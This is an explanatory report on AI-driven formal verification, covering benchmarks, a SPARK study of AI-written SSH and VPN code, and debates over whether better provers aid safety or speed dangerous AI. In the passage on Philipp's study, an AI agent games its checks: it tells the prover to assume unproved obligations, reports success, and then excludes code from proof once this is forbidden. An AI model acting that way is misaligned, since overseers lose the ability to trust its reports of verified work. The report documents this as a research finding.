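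These tasks are short and mostly self-contained. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 real Lean projects, including verified compilers, where a proof may depend on definitions in many files. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, proved 41% when given only the definitions and lemmas it needed, and 35% when given as much of the project as would fit. Aristotle, a specialised prover, proved 69% of an easier subset of 100 tasks.

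Newer models have beaten most of these scores. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) let GPT-5.4 search Lean's mathematical library and make up to 50 model calls on each of 423 vericoding specs. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) ran three general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, on the 100-task subset of VeriSoftBench.

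| Benchmark | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, Lean tasks | 18%, best single model (2025) | 95% of 423 tasks (May 2026) |
| Thakur and colleagues' exercises, start to finish | at most 1 of 161 (2025) | up to 96% of those with sound specs (May 2026) |
| VeriSoftBench, 100-task subset | 69% (February 2026) | 93–100% for Claude Code and Codex, 67% for OpenCode (October 2026) |

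Some of the accepted proofs in the last row use lemmas from the original projects that contain holes or rely on calculations outside Lean's kernel. Under a stricter rule that excludes these proofs, Claude Code and Codex solved 82 to 89 of the 100 tasks. Lwin did not run the full set of 500. Running either agent on all 100 tasks cost between $68 and $157, which is very little compared with a proof engineer's salary.

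Larger projects are still difficult. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on 43 projects that require writing programs and proofs across several modules. The best agent completed 27, and every agent failed on the same 10. *Vero* attributes the failures to the difficulty of organising a large project, since the agents can handle the individual proofs.

A program can also be proved to meet its spec and still be useless. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI agent produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers translated these into Python and ran the original tests, 6 passed, 44 ran too slowly and 2 used too much memory. The translation may explain some of the slowness, but the specs had not required the programs to be fast.

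### An AI-written SSH program with a perfect proof record

The closest thing to a trial of Dougherty's plan is *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp 2026), a July study by an engineer at the German security company secunet. Philipp had AI agents use SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for formal analysis, to write and verify encryption routines, a VPN program, an SSH program and a messaging client. Philipp chose the direction and reviewed specifications but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

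SPARK's prover breaks each program down into proof obligations, small claims such as "this index stays inside the array". It proved all 49,280 of them. For most of the software, including the SSH program, the proofs rule out only run-time errors such as overflows. They show that a few simpler components, including the AES cipher, compute the right result.

In the SSH program, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. Every obligation still passed, because none of them covered the order of the fields. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, also appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet decrypted incorrectly. In another program, an encoding routine was correct only for the smallest key size, and standard test data for the larger sizes exposed the error.

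The agent also cheated. When it could not prove some obligations, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp caught this and forbade it, the agent began excluding pieces of code from the proof. Philipp could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, legitimately has to be excluded.

The agent needed about six hours of supervision to write and verify one component, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, but calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on a single case.

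This is good evidence for Dougherty's view that proofs work best alongside other defences. It also suggests a limit, since the test that caught the swapped fields needed an established SSH program to connect to, and new software often has no established program to test against.

### The alien's proof

In the 2023 warning, *speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*, Dougherty imagined an alien sending a one-gigabyte Coq file presented as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Dougherty wrote that running the file successfully would not oblige anyone to believe the hypothesis. A proof that nobody understands is only evidence, and a gigabyte of text is too long for anyone to read. In the comments, Dougherty considered splitting such a file among 1,000 experts and guessed that this would give two or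 three times as much assurance as trusting the software alone.

Some proofs are now too long for most people to read. Dougherty and collaborators mention one about packing spheres, which the AI company Math Inc completed in hundreds of thousands of lines. Engineers can run such a proof through a second, independently written checker, as Lwin did with many of the VeriSoftBench proofs, and use Comparator to confirm that it proves the intended theorem.

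Someone would still have to confirm that the theorem in the alien's file was the Riemann hypothesis, but they could do that without reading the proof. The hypothesis takes one sentence to state, and mathematicians have long agreed on its meaning.

Dougherty's claim is still true in the narrow sense that a successful check is evidence. But if several independent checkers accepted the file and people had confirmed the theorem, the evidence would be so strong that disbelief would be hard to justify. Dougherty was also thinking of an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao, and of the idea that mathematics advances through people's understanding of proofs, which a successful check doesn't provide.

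The important difference for security is in the theorem being proved. The SSH program passed every proof obligation but still could not exchange encrypted messages. Its users had no one-sentence statement, agreed on for more than a century, of what it was supposed to do.

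## Does better AI theorem proving help safety more than it speeds up dangerous AI?

Most of the money behind AI provers comes from people who want to automate mathematics. Dougherty guessed that they spent between $100 million and almost $10 billion on it in 2025. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a much smaller £20 million call for cybersecurity, with about £2.5–3.5 million for each team that builds verified software. Dougherty has repeatedly warned that the investment in provers won't turn into AI security "by default", and that people who care about security will have to apply the provers to it.

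### Would solving mathematics solve software?

Dougherty likes to say that the mathematics companies plan to make money through "something something Curry-Howard". The Curry-Howard correspondence is a close match between proofs and programs. In programming, a type describes what kind of thing a piece of data is, such as a whole number or a list. A theorem is like a type, and a proof of the theorem is like a program that produces something of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B are true, then B and A are true" is a program that takes a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B, and swaps them. Lean is built on this idea, so its kernel checks a proof by checking that a program has the right type.

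Sometimes the program is useful in its own right. For example, a proof that every list has an ordered rearrangement contains a sorting program if it shows how to construct that rearrangement. This might suggest that an AI that can prove anything can program anything.

Dougherty used to invoke the Curry–Howard correspondence loosely and later regretted it. Much ordinary software is a series of commands that change the computer's memory. When engineers verify such software, they usually use some form of Hoare logic to prove statements like "if x is 3 before this command runs, then x is 4 afterwards". The proof is separate from the program, and nobody runs the proof. The correspondence therefore gives no reason to expect an AI that is good at proofs to write good software of this kind. Dougherty had mostly meant the more modest claim that learning to write Lean proofs makes a model unusually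 good at reasoning about programs, which may be true but needs evidence.

In 2026 Dougherty and three collaborators gave several reasons for doubt. A theorem in mathematics is usually short, but proving it can take ingenuity and ideas from distant fields. A theorem about software can be enormous because it has to describe a whole codebase, but most steps of the proof are simple inductions like the one for isort. Von Hippel, one of the collaborators, could think of one exception. A proof about TCP, a protocol for sending data reliably over the internet, needed the fact that the powers of a number between 0 and 1 approach zero. That fact was very hard to prove because von Hippel's proof assistant had no theory of irrational numbers.

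Mathematicians working in Lean can also use Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems, whereas almost every theorem about a piece of software is new. Researchers are building CSLib, a similar library for computer science, but Dougherty doubts that everyday software uses much of what computer science students learn. Programmers also keep changing their specs and want an updated proof after every change, while a mathematician needs a proof about sphere packing only once and can wait days for it.

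The collaborators admitted in a footnote that Math Inc's long sphere-packing proof might be a counterexample, because the company probably had to solve the same problem of keeping track of a huge project. This counterexample would be serious, since the size of software proofs was one of their main reasons for expecting mathematical skill not to carry over to software.

Harmonic, a company founded to build an AI mathematician, has provided some evidence that skill at proving mathematical theorems carries over to verifying programs. *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes how Harmonic tested its model Aristotle on VERINA, a benchmark of programs with Lean specs. Aristotle proved that 160 of 189 programs met their specs and that another 23 did not. One of the 23 was supposed to return the k most frequent numbers in a list. The spec required equally frequent numbers to appear in the order in which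 they first occurred, and Aristotle found that the program broke this rule for the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 when k was 2. Harmonic attributed this failure to a flaw in the spec.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks. The benchmark supplied the programs and specs, so Aristotle only had to write proofs, and Harmonic's examples are textbook algorithms such as selection sort. Harmonic also doesn't say how much code was in Aristotle's training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of its skill came from training on mathematics.

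Harmonic's move into software fits Dougherty's late 2025 forecast that most mathematics companies would turn to program synthesis in 2026. Dougherty offered to bet on it, although one company had insisted that it only wanted to solve mathematics problems. By early 2026, people at Math Inc and at Axiom, another mathematics company, had hinted to Dougherty and collaborators that they were working on secure program synthesis. Dougherty also made a much riskier forecast that companies that skipped mathematics and went straight to program synthesis would take a substantial lead.

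Even if both forecasts come true, the companies may not sell security. Von Hippel's start-up, Benchify, began with code review based on formal methods but dropped it because ordinary software was so hard to specify and verify. This somewhat supports Dougherty's warning about what happens by default.

### Proof checkers as a training signal

Companies can also use a proof checker such as Lean to train the models that write proofs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Human scoring is slow and expensive, and a model can pass software tests with code that works only on the tested inputs. Lean can score proofs cheaply and automatically, giving one point if a proof checks and zero if it contains any error.

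In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that this score is much harder to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case. A model could still exploit a weak specification or a bug in the checker, but few other subjects offer a score as good.

Capabilities spillover occurs if what a model learns from proving theorems is also useful for other tasks. Harmonic's founders are counting on this. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, they expect a model trained on mathematics to reason better in science and engineering too, and they think training against Lean could let it keep improving indefinitely. An investor's profile of a company is not good evidence that this will happen, but it shows that a company can make spillover part of its business plan.

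*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, *Let's Reason Formally*, which found, according to its subtitle, that mixing natural-language and formal reasoning makes language models better at mathematics. That finding doesn't show whether training on proofs also makes them better at AI research. To measure that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one on proofs and the other on ordinary programming tasks, and compare how well they do AI research.

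Dougherty's own forecast assumes quite a lot of spillover from theorem proving to program synthesis. Dougherty roughly agreed with the AI company Morph that a scorer as good as Lean would give companies that train on formal proofs an advantage in program synthesis. If so, training on proofs is also a good way to make an AI that writes software for AI companies.

Proofs work well for some of that software, such as faster versions of slow calculations, where "gives the same results as the slow version" is a nearly complete spec. But such proofs can't show that a new training method will produce a smarter model, which researchers have to find out by experiment. Better provers would probably speed up AI engineering more than AI research, unless their reasoning skills also transfer to research.

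Spillover also affects the timing Dougherty's plan depends on. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Dougherty bets that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it can cause a catastrophe. Defenders would use the time in between to harden software. In response to Dougherty's forecast, one reader said that AI might not be able to rewrite whole codebases well enough to matter until 2027 or 2028. If training on proofs speeds up AI in general, both the tools and the danger arrive sooner, and defenders don't necessarily gain any time.

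### What Dougherty publishes and what Dougherty withholds

Dougherty judges this trade-off by asking whether work counts as defensive acceleration, a term from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin describes it as speeding up technology while favouring technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them cause harm.

Dougherty applied this test in late 2025 when writing about Logical Intelligence, a company that doubts that language models should write programs as plain text. It prefers tree search, in which a system builds a program step by step, tries several ways of continuing, and spends more effort on the promising ones. Dougherty didn't expect large gains until someone combined tree search with large-scale learning, the approach that made language models capable. Dougherty had some loose ideas about how to do this but decided not to write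 them down, because the combination might be a "superpower" that neither safety researchers nor society was ready for, and Dougherty was not convinced that it would mostly help defence.

Dougherty treated other AI skills as more or less inevitable. ARIA had wanted to fund a new organisation to adapt frontier AI to the Safeguarded AI programme, including its special language for models, specs and proofs. In 2025 Dalrymple concluded that frontier models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues they would probably choose no applicant, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training models to building tools. Dougherty thought the reasoning was roughly right and was mainly surprised that ARIA hadn't expected this from the start.

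ARIA's work will still help improve frontier models despite the cancellation. ARIA plans to release its tools openly so that AI companies can train on problems such as verifying a firewall for connections between power stations. Dalrymple calls this a win-win, because models trained on the tools will be better at using them. That is true, but the training will also make the models better at formal reasoning, and the companies can use them for whatever they like.

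Dougherty was once stricter about this sort of help. In *What's the deal with evals*, Dougherty complained that evals, which are tests of what AI systems can do, have "steep capabilities externalities" because every new chart encourages AI companies to raise their scores. Dougherty concluded that anyone who wanted to build an eval for defence had to meet a very high standard, and that philanthropists shouldn't pay for evals that companies would build anyway.

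Yet Dougherty has helped build several benchmarks for verified programming, and Forall lists evals and training environments as the first step in its plan. A training environment is a set of automatically scored tasks on which a model can practise. In early 2026 Dougherty gave full marks to an article by Kathleen Fisher and Gopal Sarma that called for releasing evals and training environments quickly, so that the next generation of models would be especially good at cyber defence.

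These positions can be reconciled. A new search method might make AI better at every kind of programming, and perhaps no one else would have found it soon. But AI companies will train their models on something anyway, and a set of tasks about securing SSH servers would at least give those models training in work that defenders need.

Dougherty's benchmarks are much more general than that. The vericoding benchmark gives a model credit for any program that provably meets its spec, whatever the program is for, so a company could use it to train a model that is better at programming in general. If companies will acquire this skill anyway, the benchmark does little harm, but it also does little good. By Dougherty's earlier standard, it would have to give defenders something they wouldn't otherwise get. Dougherty doesn't estimate in any of these posts how much defenders would gain or how much dangerous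 AI would speed up.

Careful eval design might improve the balance. Someone who had worked on WMDP, a benchmark about knowledge that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, told Dougherty that the team had deliberately included less harmful material because it didn't want to publish a precise score for how dangerous a model was. Another commenter suggested designing evals for defensive AI and keeping them private. That would limit the spillover, but it would also prevent most companies from training on the evals, which Fisher and Sarma want them to do.

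Safety work can also help AI companies by supplying them with staff. Dougherty has worried about giving career advice to newcomers who start out on safety funding and fellowships and then join a frontier company, and has considered being more selective about whom to help.

### The needle-exchange argument

Dougherty's short 2026 post *AI Security is Harm Reduction* gives a moral argument for working on AI security despite such worries. In the early 1990s, people who injected drugs in Philadelphia were getting AIDS from shared needles. The local chapter of ACT UP, an AIDS activist group, began handing out clean ones, which grew into a non-profit called Prevention Point. Police made many arrests because needles counted as drug paraphernalia, but after a legal battle the city got an exemption that still stands. Supporters said that people were going to inject drugs anyway, so they might as well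 come to less harm, while opponents said the activists were condoning drug use.

Dougherty applies the supporters' argument to recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI systems to build more capable successors. Dougherty doesn't condone it but expects companies to do it anyway, and would rather they did it securely. Dougherty's friends and family are puzzled that someone who disapproves of AI works on it, and Dougherty admits to sometimes being puzzled too.

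One commenter questioned whether the companies would go ahead regardless, even if nobody like Dougherty were around to help and going ahead meant letting attackers steal everything. The commenter worried that companies put so many resources into dangerous acceleration because they know others will step in to reduce the harm. In that case, the companies would be making a threat that works only because people like Dougherty respond to it. Dougherty did not answer in the thread.

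The objection identifies a weakness in the analogy. A company can plan its spending around the help it expects from outsiders, but people don't generally become addicted to drugs by planning around expected help. Large AI companies can also pay for their own security, however. If every outside expert refused to help them, they might hire more engineers and continue pursuing self-improvement after some delay. The length of that delay is hard to judge from outside. In a discussion of the staff who do this work, Dougherty guessed that 80–90% of the relevant knowledge is private. That is equal reason to doubt the commenter's theory and Dougherty's premise that nothing will stop the companies.

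Another commenter was more hopeful about self-improvement, suggesting that an AI making itself faster might turn parts of its network into ordinary code, which people could understand and verify. This would avoid Dougherty's objection to proofs about neural networks, but only if future systems develop that way.

The commenter's worry about companies relying on outside help applies more to some of Dougherty's work than to the rest. Forall wants to build a cloud system for AI that meets SL5, a security level meant to keep out the most capable governments. A company that can't protect its models has a reason to hold back. Such a system would remove that reason, although it would also make the models harder to steal. Forall also wants to harden infrastructure. A verified firewall at a water company does almost nothing to make self-improvement safer for an AI company's own business, so it gives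 the AI company little reason to speed up.
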